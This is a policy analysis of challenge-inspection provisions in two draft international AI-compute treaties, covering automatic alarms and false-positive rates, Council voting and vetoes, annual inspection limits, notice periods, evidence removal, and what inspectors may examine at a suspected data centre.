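1. A challenge inspection traditionally begins when one state formally accuses another.
2. States are reluctant to make that accusation, above all when the suspect has a powerful patron.
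3. The right therefore goes unused in the cases where the suspect is best protected.
4. An AI treaty should therefore let anomalies in computing data trigger inspections without an accuser.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about patrons, which has little published evidence to support it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the Uppsala database of 33 treaties to report figures on national technical means, remote monitoring and who carries out inspections. They say they also analysed past challenge inspections, but they give no figures and leave those findings to further research.

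The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention fits the claim only loosely. States also never requested challenge inspections of suspects without a patron, so something else must discourage requests too. They may fear that an inspection will find nothing, prefer milder procedures, or have few suspicions strong enough to pursue. Public accusation was evidently not the obstacle in Sudan's case, because the United States accused the government publicly and several countries then asked for clarification instead of an inspection.

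Nuclear inspections offer better support. Under the Additional Protocols, which led to far more investigations of suspect sites, the IAEA itself seeks access. This suggests that requests are easier for an institution to make, but it supports letting the agency's staff initiate them rather than a computer. Both drafts already provide something close to this through the Information Consolidation division.

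One clear advantage of automation over staff judgment is that a fixed rule would apply equally to data centres in Virginia and Khartoum, while officials can come under pressure to overlook a powerful country. Whether this justifies automation depends on how often the rule would be wrong.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose an agency monitors 2,000 facilities, two of which are breaking the treaty. Its alarm catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the other facilities. On average, it would flag 1.9 violators and 40 innocent facilities. Only about one flag in 22 would identify an actual violator, even though the alarm classifies about 98% of facilities correctly.

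The result depends heavily on how many facilities the alarm covers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. For capacities above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. These counts include data centres of every kind. The table uses two violators and the same error rates throughout.

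| Facilities covered | Violators flagged | Innocent facilities flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 1.9 | 7 | 22% |
| 1,325 | 1.9 | 26 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 40 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 200 | 0.9% |
| 30,000 | 1.9 | 600 | 0.3% |

Even the last row may be optimistic, because a hidden cluster may not be in a building that looks like a data centre. A load of 0.1 megawatts is normal for a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. A 2% error rate across one million of them would produce 20,000 false alarms. Larger loads have innocent explanations too. Smelters, paper mills and hospitals draw power continuously, and US energy statistics identify 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts.

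The assumed 95% detection rate is also optimistic for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that, in a test, found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. A thousand-chip cluster needs about one megawatt, and its cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

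Requiring two signals would remove most false alarms. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, the 42 flags would fall to fewer than three, of which 1.8 on average would be real. Independent signals are hard to find, though. Electricity use and waste heat measure almost the same thing, so a paper mill that looks suspicious on one could look suspicious on the other. Chip sales records would make a better second test.

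A false alarm also matters less if the response to it is mild. The agency could start by asking the operator what the building is for, and many cases would end there. Once inspectors had cleared a cryptocurrency mine, they could take it off the list before the next round. Frequent visits might also make inspections less insulting to the host country. But every unnecessary visit risks exposing confidential information, and a country that hosts many data centres would bear most of the burden.

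### Who would control the alarm

Someone has to decide what counts as an anomaly, but neither Koopmanschap and Barten nor the Uppsala proposal specifies what should trigger a response. The choice is political as well as technical. A lower threshold would catch more violators but cause more false alarms, and states with large computing industries would want a high one. Publishing the threshold would help a violator stay just below it, but keeping it secret would prevent states from checking that the agency applied it fairly.

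Article III of the ISIA draft gives some idea of how the decision might work. The Technical Secretariat proposes changes to inspection protocols through the Director-General, and a majority of the Council approves them. In an emergency, the Director-General can change some other rules alone for thirty days, including the limits on training, but not the rules on inspections. The Director-General can, however, create and disband technical divisions, apparently including the one that would run the alarm.

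In the coalition draft, any member of the Executive Council can veto the CTB's decisions. This means that the United States and China, the two countries with the most to hide from each other, could at first each block a new alarm or a change in its settings.

A suspected country could also withhold or falsify the data that would raise an alarm. Its government could falsify power-grid records, and the operators of a secret project would volunteer nothing. Data on chip exports are harder to manipulate because other countries hold them, but they would not cover chips the suspected country made itself.

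### Whether someone should have to accuse

The main argument for naming the accuser is accountability. A government that demands an inspection risks its reputation if the accusation proves baseless, so it has a reason to check its evidence first. This should discourage states from using inspections to look for commercial or military secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a financial penalty for abuse, a provision that Article X of the AI drafts lacks.

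Supporters of automatic triggers can reply that naming the accuser does not guarantee honesty, since a government may invent evidence, or stay silent to protect a source or a trade deal. The agency could also be held accountable if it recorded every alarm and let outside experts measure how many were wrong. Nobody can do this with a government's private reasons for accusing or staying silent. Both drafts already limit the number of inspections in each country, which restricts fishing expeditions.

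An annual quota could let a state request inspections without accusing anyone of cheating or waiting for an alarm. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Each was a routine entitlement, so using one did not imply that the other side had cheated. But those inspections were highly structured and verified known hardware. An AI treaty would have to extend quotas to undeclared sites, where the host has more reason to object.

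An alarm could also trigger the procedure already in the drafts. The treaty could define an unexplained anomaly as credible information, and the agency would then have to question the host and report the answer to the Council. The host would probably explain most of the 42 flags, and no state would need to accuse another over the few that remained. But the Council would still have to vote on those, and a patron on the Council could protect the suspected state.

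## Who approves an inspection and how many are allowed

The voting rule determines how far a patron on the Council can protect a suspected state. In the ISIA draft, a patron has one of fifteen votes. In the coalition draft, either the United States or China can block any inspection, including one of its own territory, by withholding its agreement.

### A majority of fifteen

Article III of the ISIA draft reserves five of the Council's 15 seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, with a fair spread across regions. Each Council member has one vote, and none has a veto. If approval takes eight votes, the five permanent members need the votes of at least three elected members to approve an inspection,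 and eight elected members could approve one that all five opposed.

The ISIA draft leaves some doubt about whether an inspection needs eight votes. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means 8 of the 15 members. Article III requires only "a majority" and sets the quorum at two-thirds, or ten members. If it means a majority of those who attend, six votes are enough when only ten members do. Another clause in Article III counts only members "present and voting". It seems to cover changes to technical rules, but it opens by referring to all "matters of substance", which could include inspections. If it does, abstentions would not count, and with ten members present and five abstaining, an inspection could pass by three votes to two.

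| Reading of "majority" | Votes needed if all 15 attend | Votes needed if 10 attend |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 8 | 8 |
| Members present | 8 | 6 |
| Members present and voting | 8, or fewer if some abstain | 6, or fewer if some abstain |

The text best supports the first reading, because Article X deals specifically with inspections and the drafters wrote "present and voting" where they meant it. But a state that lost a vote by six to four would have an obvious legal argument for keeping inspectors out. Adding the phrase "of all its members" would remove that argument.

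Members can also block an inspection by denying the meeting a quorum. In a full meeting, eight of the fifteen members would have to withhold their support to defeat an inspection, but only six need to stay away to prevent the meeting, since the nine left are one short of a quorum. A suspected state with a seat therefore needs five other members to stay away with it. A lower quorum for inspection votes would make this harder.

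### Consensus of two

Article X of the coalition draft requires consensus for challenge inspections, repeating the rule that Article III sets for all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council. A proposal fails if the members cannot agree. MIRI's summary calls the rule "unanimous consensus".

Neither article bars the inspected state from taking part, and Scher and colleagues' notes on them contain no exception. The United States could therefore block an inspection in the United States, and China could block one in China. Two provisions in Article III of the coalition draft come close to removing this power. The Council may delegate specific powers to the CTB, possibly including the approval of inspections, but each Council member could still veto the CTB's decision. The Council may also invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but those parties cannot vote.

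A founder can keep inspectors out without breaking the agreement by voting against an inspection of itself, because the duty to give access begins only after the Council has called for an inspection.

Adding members would make approval harder, since each would have a veto. If each member independently approved 90% of justified inspections, two members would together approve 81% of them, five members 59% and fifteen members 21%. Under the ISIA draft's eight-vote rule, the same fifteen members would approve nearly all of them. Real governments don't decide independently, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. Scher and colleagues expect any new members to be states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, which are also among the most likely to have something worth inspecting.

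### Three sites under three rules

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote to block it. If the council does nothing, the inspection happens, whereas inaction under either AI draft means no inspection. The council has 41 members, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* on Kris Yotam's wiki, so blocking a request takes 31 votes. If the requesting and inspected states both have seats, neither votes, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote against it.

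| Location of the site | ISIA draft (eight-vote reading) | Coalition draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Needs 8 of 15 votes; the United States has one | The United States can stop it alone | Goes ahead unless 31 members vote against; the United States has no vote |
| China | Needs 8 of 15 votes; China has one | China can stop it alone | Goes ahead unless 31 members vote against; China has no vote |
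| A third state | Needs 8 of 15 votes; the state has one only if it holds a seat | Needs both the United States and China; the state has no vote | Goes ahead unless 31 members vote against; the state has no vote |

The ISIA draft treats sites in the United States and China identically, but alliances would make an inspection in China slightly easier to approve. If Britain and France vote with the United States, and Russia votes with China, then China and Russia would need six of the ten elected members to approve an inspection in the United States. The three Western members would need five to approve one in China. The elected members would decide both cases, so both powers would have reason to seek their support.

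The third case varies most under the coalition draft, where a state with close ties to Washington or Beijing could rely on its patron's veto. The Uppsala group proposed automatic triggers because of this situation. Under the ISIA draft, a patron would have to persuade seven other members to withhold their support, or five to stay away with it. A state without a patron has less protection under the coalition draft than under the ISIA draft, because two governments can send inspectors in instead of eight. It still has more than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where one state's request is enough unless 31 members vote against it.

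On a two-member Council, the convention's rule would require both members to vote against an inspection to stop it, because three-quarters of two is one and a half. If the inspected state could not vote, nobody could stop an inspection of either founder. On the ISIA draft's Council, blocking an inspection would take 12 votes.

### Why two governments have control

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control because no agreement can work without them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly, which is easier when few governments have to approve a change. They repeated these reasons in a shorter 2026 conference version. In MIRI's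 *The Coalition* (2025), the same team compares the arrangement to defensive military alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

The two governments also have a claim based on their funding. Under the coalition draft, members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget, while the ISIA draft divides the cost among all parties.

The history of international organisations partly supports their caution. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, early organisations required unanimity because people believed that imposing a decision on a state would violate its sovereignty. Technical unions began voting by majority in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Unanimity was impractical for them, and states risked little by giving up their vetoes because the unions had limited authority. Technical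 experts also accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. A Council that can send foreigners into a secret military building has much more authority than those unions did, and its members would probably be diplomats.

These arguments support giving the United States and China a large say over the rules, but they give much weaker support for letting either country vote on an inspection of itself. Approving an inspection does not change the agreement, so the need for flexibility does not apply. The two countries are essential to the agreement because they are the centres of frontier AI development, which is also why the other members would most want to inspect them.

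The likely defence is that neither state would join on other terms, but both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives them no vote on a challenge inspection of their own territory. That precedent isn't conclusive, because no state has ever requested such an inspection, so neither has had to admit one. They may also expect inspectors to learn more from a data centre than from a chemical plant.

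Other countries face the danger that the United States and China would police them and leave each other alone. One commenter on *The Coalition* favors something close to this, hoping that the two powers will act as the United States and Russia did over nuclear weapons. The commenter reasons that confronting each other is very risky, and that keeping the technology from countries further behind is much less so. A third country would have little reason to accept inspections on that basis. It could request an inspection in Nevada or Xinjiang, but the host could veto it, while the two powers could approve inspections of the third country's sites.

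### What independent verification adds

Under the coalition draft, each of the two founders has a vote and also runs its own verification effort on top of its existing intelligence services. Both efforts draw on the CTB's unfiltered data, including declarations, chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Scher and colleagues argue that with two separate efforts, an error or failure in one does not leave a violation undetected.

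The founders would also have inspectors inside declared facilities. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could not start until on-site inspectors representing the United States and China had both approved it in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The two governments would also interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics. A founder could therefore often settle a suspicion at a declared site without a challenge inspection.

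None of this gives anyone access to an undeclared building. Suppose the disused factory with the secret tenth data centre is in one of the founding countries. The other founder's satellites detect waste heat, and the CTB's register lists no chips at that address. Unfiltered data makes such a mismatch easier to spot. But the declarations and monitoring data cover only the nine sites the host declared, and the factory has no inspection results because the host vetoed the inspection. The other founder is more suspicious but still cannot tell whether the factory holds a forbidden cluster or a cryptocurrency mine.

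The veto is evidence of a violation, but its strength depends on how often innocent states veto inspections. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the factory holds a forbidden cluster, and that a guilty host would veto an inspection 95% of the time. If an innocent host would veto half the time, the veto raises the rival's estimate to about 45%. If an innocent host would veto only 10% of the time, the estimate rises to about 80%. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, so innocent vetoes could be common.

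Third countries would get less from this arrangement. The CTB has no duty to share its full data with them, and they can see sensitive material only if the Council invites them to a debate. If the United States vetoed an inspection that Brazil had requested, Brazil would have to rely on its own intelligence or on what China chose to share.

The strongest argument for the coalition draft's rule is that the founders would deal with each other repeatedly. Each would want access to the other's suspected sites, and a government that vetoed one inspection could expect a veto in return. They might trade an inspection in Nevada for one in Xinjiang. This could work while both had similar suspicions and secrets. It would fail in the situation the inspection right is meant for, when one government is running a project so valuable that it would give up all access to the other's sites to protect it.

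Barring the inspected state from voting would solve much of the problem while keeping control with the two powers. With two members on the Council, the other founder would decide alone. The United States and Russia accepted something similar in New START, which set annual inspection quotas and let each side inspect without the other's agreement each time. Under such a rule, the annual limit would be a founder's main protection against harassment.

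### The limit of twenty a year

Both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. The limit applies to inspections that take place, so states may make any number of requests. Each inspection counts towards the limit of the country where the site is located, regardless of who owns the site. For example, an inspection of an American company's data centre in the Gulf would count towards the host country's 20.

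The ISIA draft requires a majority of the Council to change the limit, and the coalition draft requires consensus. Each draft uses the same rule for approving an inspection, so any group with enough votes to approve a twenty-first inspection can also raise the limit to allow it. The limit therefore protects a state only if members are reluctant to change it. The same group could also lower the limit, even to zero, because neither draft sets a minimum.

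The coalition draft's limit on the number of inspections gives the founders almost no extra protection, because they can already veto any inspection of themselves. It protects other states only slightly more, because the United States and China can agree to raise it at any time.

The limit is the same for a country with ten data centres as for one with thousands. Suppose inspectors know that one of several equally suspicious buildings in a country hides a forbidden cluster, and they visit 20 buildings a year without repeating any.

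| Suspicious buildings | Chance of finding the cluster within a year | Average time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | About 3 months |
| 40 | 50% | About 1 year |
| 400 | 5% | About 10 years |
| 2,000 | 1% | About 50 years |

A thousand-chip cluster could finish a prohibited training run in about three weeks, so even the timing in the first row is slow. Inspectors would need intelligence that narrows the search to a few buildings. At the error rates assumed earlier, an automatic alarm would not be precise enough, because a country with 1,000 monitored facilities could expect about 21 flags, which is more than the limit.

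Article V of the ISIA draft forbids a state to spread its AI chips over more locations than the agency can monitor, and lets the agency order the state to use fewer. This rule applies to declared facilities, which are already under continuous monitoring, so it does little to narrow the search for undeclared ones. A large economy would still have its ordinary data centres, factories and warehouses, and a hidden cluster would be hard to pick out among them.

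For a small state, by contrast, the limit would be little protection against a hostile majority. If the state had ten data centres, inspectors could visit each one twice a year. Many of the inspections might also come at the start. Challenge inspections during the 120 days when states move their chips into declared facilities would count towards the 20, so one every six days would use up the year's allowance by the end of that period. A large state that had held back some chips could then expect no more challenge inspections until the next year, unless the Council raised the limit.

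The Chemical Weapons Convention has no annual limit on challenge inspections and relies on its council to stop abusive requests. An AI agreement could instead set a limit that rises with the size of a country's computing industry, with a minimum for every country. If that size were calculated from a country's own declarations, the country could lower its limit by hiding chips. Suppliers' delivery records would be a safer basis, at least for countries that import their chips.

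## How much notice is given and what happens during the wait

The coalition draft gives the host state 24 hours to grant inspectors access after the Council calls for an inspection. The ISIA draft also allows 24 hours, counted from when the agency calls for the inspection. This is a fifth of the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host at an undeclared site.

Starting the notice period with the agency's call may give inspectors an advantage. The ISIA draft doesn't require the agency to call immediately after the vote, so the agency could first send a team towards the site. Under the coalition draft, the Council's decision and its call are probably the same event, so inspectors would have to set off before they knew the result to gain the same advantage.

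Some hosts would have more than 24 hours' warning. Neither draft requires anyone to tell the suspected state about a request before the call, but a state with a seat on the Council would hear about a request while the Council was considering it and could warn an ally.

### Watching the exits

During the 24 hours, the site "may be surveilled", and officials may inspect any people or vehicles that leave. Unlike the convention, the AI drafts cover people on foot, which makes sense because a person can carry a trained model out on a small drive.

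In the ISIA draft, these officials may come from the agency or from "a signatory Party". The coalition draft mentions only officials "from a Party". The inspected state is a party, so on a literal reading its own police could carry out the searches, which would do little to reassure the state that requested the inspection. The requesting state could also send officials, because the rule that both states must approve the inspection team does not clearly apply to the officials at the gates.

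Scher and colleagues describe a joint arrangement in which domestic authorities and international personnel would go to the largest known data centres on the agreement's first day to stop anyone smuggling chips out, with support from aerial surveillance. The same arrangement could work at a suspected site.

Neither draft gives the officials power to seize what they find. But both require 14 days' notice before a state moves AI chips, so a lorry full of unreported chips would be evidence of a violation. The host might invoke an exception that allows it to report emergency transfers afterwards.

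The right to search people and vehicles applies only during the wait. Baker worries that a host could move chips during the inspection itself, into areas that inspectors won't check again. Baker proposes checking items that leave the data centre or any room the team has not yet inspected, and using video surveillance. An AI agreement could extend the exit checks until the team leaves.

### Getting to the site

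Exit checks work only if someone reaches the exits in time. The duty to give access within 24 hours implies that the host must let the inspection team into the country by then, but it does not clearly require the host to admit other officials earlier to watch the exits. Neither draft covers visas, landing rights or a point of entry. If a visa takes 12 hours, half the wait may pass before any foreign official arrives.

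The inspection team could also be delayed, because the drafts set no deadline for the two states to approve its members. Lists of approved inspectors should help, but only if the inspectors on them need no further approval for each visit.

Inspectors already working in the country could reach a suspected site faster. Both drafts provide for inspectors at declared data centres, and some of them could drive to a site nearby. A country without declared data centres might have no such inspectors.

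Remote sites take longer to reach. Both drafts require declared facilities to be accessible. For example, a team should be able to reach any covered chip cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The 12 hours exclude the flight to that airport, so a team that flew for 14 hours and then travelled for 12 would arrive 26 hours after setting out. The requirement does not apply to undeclared sites, and a government hiding a data centre would have good reason to choose somewhere less accessible.

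The host would presumably still have to admit a team that arrived late. But the right to search people and vehicles covers only the 24 hours, so the exits could go unchecked after that until the team arrived. Satellite images might show a convoy leaving, but not what was inside the trucks.

### Data that leaves by cable

A host can also send evidence away over a network. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit it in less than three minutes.

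Neither draft's rules for the wait mention network traffic. The right to surveil the site might cover it, since national technical means include cyber and signals collection. But if the traffic were encrypted, an outside observer might learn how much data had left the site without learning what it was, and observation alone would not stop the transfer.

Stronger controls exist for data centres that inspectors already monitor. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest strong security to keep trained models from leaving a data centre, and a limit on the connection between a group of chips and the outside world. The limit would leave enough capacity for a model to answer questions in text but too little for the chips to take part efficiently in a larger training run elsewhere. Someone has to install these controls in advance,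 so they would not help at a secret site.

At an undeclared site, the treaty could require the host to disconnect outside links as soon as it receives notice of an inspection. This could do serious harm if the building served a hospital or a bank. A milder rule would require the network operator to record how much data leaves and where it goes, much as the convention requires the host to record vehicles. Inspectors would have to trust records from an operator that the host might control.

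### From a first question to entry

A state that suspects a violation can request an inspection immediately or ask the other state for an explanation first. Article XI of the ISIA draft gives the suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to provide clarification. The coalition draft keeps both periods.

| Stage | Asking for an explanation first | Requesting an inspection immediately |
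|---|---|---|
| The suspected state acknowledges the question | Up to 36 hours | Skipped |
| It provides clarification | Up to 5 days | Skipped |
| The Council decides | No clear deadline | No clear deadline |
| The host gives access | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Total, excluding the Council's decision | Up to 6 days | Up to 1 day |

The first total assumes that the five days start when the suspected state receives the question. The drafts do not specify this, but the convention's equivalent period, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, starts with the request. If the five days started with the acknowledgement, the total would be seven and a half days.

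The Council's decision could take much longer than any other stage. The Council may ask for more information before it votes, and neither draft limits how long that can take. One clause in the ISIA draft requires a vote if members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, but it may apply only to changes in technical rules. By contrast, the convention gives its council 12 hours to stop an inspection.

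Asking the suspected state for an explanation first also warns it. Exit checks do not begin until the inspection is called, so a guilty host would have at least the five days, plus the time the Council takes to deliberate, to move equipment without anyone searching its trucks. The requesting state may still prefer to ask first when it thinks there is an innocent explanation, because a good answer would spare both sides an inspection. If it suspects deliberate concealment, it should go straight to the Council.

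### How fast a violation could finish

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the drafts' two training limits if the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed.

| H100-equivalents | New training run (10^24 FLOP) | Further training (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 292 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 42 minutes |

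Scher and colleagues give shorter times for new training runs, at 11.7 days for 1,000 H100-equivalents and 1.2 days for 10,000. Their figures match chips that run at half of full speed and compute at 8-bit precision, which is about twice as fast. Using 8-bit arithmetic would not help a developer stay under the limit, because the drafts count those operations in full.

If a state becomes suspicious on the day a new training run starts and asks for an explanation first, and the Council then takes one day to decide, inspectors could enter about a week later. A run on 1,000 chips would still have about three weeks left, but a run on 10,000 chips would have ended before the explanation was due. If the state instead requested an inspection immediately and the Council again took one day to decide, inspectors could enter after two days, when the 10,000-chip run would have less than a day left. Further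 training on 1,000 chips could also finish before the explanation was due.

The comparison shows that inspectors cannot count on interrupting a run on a large cluster. But they can still find the chips after the run has ended, and an undeclared cluster is a violation regardless of what it has computed. Removing the cluster would also prevent the next run.

The table also leaves out the time needed to build a cluster. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest frontier data centre build so far took around four months. Smaller sites could take less time, but other states would have a chance to notice a large project before training began. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100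 to be quite difficult to find.

A very large cluster can therefore break the limit in hours, but it is hard to hide. Hiding a very small cluster is easy, but it needs most of a year to break the limit. Clusters of around a thousand chips are harder to deal with because they may escape notice and can finish a run within a month.

Scher and colleagues set the limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current methods, so passing it would not in itself create a superintelligence. A run a hundred times larger than the limit would take 10,000 chips about 292 days, long enough for even the slower route to work if the Council acted. Better training methods could shorten that time by reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model.

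The drafters set short deadlines mainly to prevent attacks. Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions, but acknowledge that five days may be too long. Both drafts normally require states to try measures such as sanctions first, but make an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that believed a dangerous run would finish in three days could argue that it had no time to wait for an explanation.

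A deadline for the Council's vote would probably do more to answer that argument than a shorter period for access. If the Council took ten days to decide, cutting the access period from 24 hours to 12 would make little difference. Limiting the size of undeclared clusters gives inspectors much more time. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. Restricting a violator to 100 chips instead of 10,000 would make the run take 100 times as long, extending it from about three days to 292.

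### What a host could remove in a day

Large data centres are difficult to disguise from someone inside. Scher and colleagues point to the server racks and cooling equipment as obvious signs. The electrical connections are also hard to remove quickly. A host that took out the computers would leave what looked like an empty data centre, which would support the suspicion but not prove that the missing computers contained AI chips.

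A thousand chips fill 125 ordinary eight-chip servers, which a well-prepared crew might remove within a day if nobody checked the exits. Moving 10,000 chips would mean loading 1,250 servers, and the traffic would be easier to notice. A hundred chips fill only 13 servers, so the host could remove them in a single van. Exit checks therefore matter most at smaller sites, which satellites are also least likely to find.

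Stored data can disappear much faster. Staff could delete training code, activity logs and copies of the model within minutes, or destroy the key to an encrypted drive. Inspectors who arrived the next day might find the chips but be unable to tell what the chips had computed.

The damage done by deleting files during the wait depends on the suspected violation. If the violation is having undeclared chips, inspectors need only find the chips. At a declared data centre, the international monitors should already have records that the host cannot erase. Deletion would do the most damage when the suspected violation is banned research, because a few people with ordinary computers might leave no evidence except files.

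Both drafts forbid states from destroying AI chips without international oversight, but neither requires a host to preserve data after an inspection is called. Such a requirement would make deletion itself a violation, although inspectors would still have to detect it. It could also cover video recordings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that security cameras are already standard in data centres. Their recordings could show who removed equipment during the wait, but at a secret site the host would control the cameras.

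### Visits without notice

Few other proposals give a notice period. Wasil and colleagues refer only to "short notice". Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, which could save the days spent on an exchange between governments, but they do not say how soon inspectors could enter after an alarm.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes "periodic or surprise inspections" of data centres, chip factories and chip storage sites among its verification methods. It rates physical inspections as feasible now, but warns that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues that places short-notice inspections in the highest of four assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels not yet feasible, but they assess short-notice inspections together with destructive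 hardware testing and continuous monitoring for deception, so their judgment does not show that the inspections alone are infeasible.

The case for arriving unannounced is strongest when the evidence is digital, because even an hour's warning may be enough time to delete it. Surprise inspections also deter violations at sites that inspectors never visit, because operators there cannot count on having time to hide the evidence.

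However, an innocent host may need time to protect military or commercial secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a tradeoff in which the openness needed to prove compliance is believed to make a state less secure. Companies may also resist inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that US pharmaceutical companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest data centres and designing the visits to protect such secrets. Such a rule might exclude a thousand-chip cluster.

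A state given time to protect legitimate secrets before an inspection could also use that time to delete evidence. An agreement could reduce this problem by varying the notice with the type of site. At declared data centres, where the host has already accepted monitoring and had time to prepare, resident inspectors could check a room without warning. At an undeclared site, inspectors could watch the exits and record network traffic immediately, while the host kept its 24 hours before anyone entered. Neither draft clearly gives inspectors the right to be at the gates from the first hour, which this arrangement would require.

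## What inspectors may see and how secrets are protected

When the 24 hours are up, the host must grant "access to a suspected site". Article X of the ISIA draft adds nothing to that phrase. It does not state which rooms inspectors may enter or how long they may stay. Nor does it settle whether they may open equipment, copy logs, read code, examine a trained model, interview staff or take samples away. The matching clause in the coalition draft has the same gaps, although other articles of that draft spell out what inspectors and officials may do:

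| Situation | Access under the coalition draft |
|---|---|
| A state is moving its chips into declared facilities (Article V) | Relevant facilities, transport hubs and records |
| A developer wants to start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP (Article IV) | All training code and data, under supervision, and copies of the model on request; inspectors may not remove data or storage devices |
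| A researcher has worked on restricted topics (Article IX) | Interviews, which the researcher's home state may oversee |
| A party suspects a site (Article X) | "Access", with no details |

A host could argue that these rights were left out of Article X deliberately. It might show inspectors the loading bay and the offices, refuse to open any servers, and claim that it had complied. Domestic law on searches could restrict access further. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem through managed access, which requires the host to give as much access as possible and lists the protections it may use. The AI drafts contain no such requirement and no list of protections.

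How much access inspectors need depends on what they are trying to find out. Suppose one state suspects that a warehouse holds several thousand AI chips, and the warehouse does hold 4,000 H100s in 500 ordinary eight-chip servers.

### Whether the warehouse holds undeclared chips

Inspectors could settle most of this question by walking through the building. Scher and colleagues give a figure of 700 watts per chip, so 4,000 busy H100s would draw 2.8 megawatts, and the warehouse would need heavy electrical equipment and cooling. Inspectors would immediately recognise it as a data centre from the rows of servers.

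Inspectors would have to open the servers to learn whether a facility was an AI data centre, because other servers sit in similar racks. Scher and colleagues expect that people could identify current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packaged beside the processor) and their circuits for multiplying matrices. In practice, an inspector would probably read the model number.

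The inspectors would then add up the chips' capacity. The coalition draft measures it in Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

An H100 performs 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,840. A set of chips becomes a covered cluster when its total TPP exceeds 253,440, the equivalent of sixteen H100s. Three servers from the warehouse would be enough to prove a violation. The inspectors would still want a full count, because the number of chips determines how quickly the cluster could complete a prohibited run.

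Less specialised hardware would be harder to judge. MIRI puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 48 to 160 gaming computers in one hall could match sixteen H100s. The coalition draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that people can repurpose for AI, but the draft leaves the precise wording to an unwritten annex. Inspectors would need an agreed list of chip models and their TPP values before they set out. Otherwise, they and the host might disagree about whether a site such as an esports arena counts as a data centre.

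Inspectors can count only the machines they see, so they would need to enter every room and compare the power the building draws with the power the visible machines use. If a warehouse were drawing three megawatts and the visible equipment accounted for one, they would have reason to keep looking.

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors at declared data centres check a random sample of chips against a registry. An undeclared warehouse has no registry entry, but inspectors could use the serial numbers of chips found there to trace the shipment they came from and learn whether others from it were also missing, which would help with a wider search.

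Scher and colleagues rate inspections very useful for finding clusters of 100 or more H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 16. The warehouse is well above that range, so a team allowed to move freely and open servers should be able to answer the question in one visit.

### Whether the chips ran a prohibited training run

Servers look the same whether they trained a forbidden model last month or answered customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors need evidence of past use, and the host controls most of it.

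The cables are a first clue to whether the cluster has been used for training. According to Scher and colleagues, training with current methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Fast links across all 500 servers would show that the cluster could train a large model, but not that it had done so.

Electricity records could rule out a large training run. If the chips worked at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and use about 490 megawatt-hours for the chips alone. A run in 8-bit arithmetic might need less than half as much electricity. If the meter showed that the building had used only 50 megawatt-hours since it opened, the cluster could not plausibly have finished the run. High consumption would be weak evidence of a training run, because chips also use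 power when they serve an existing model.

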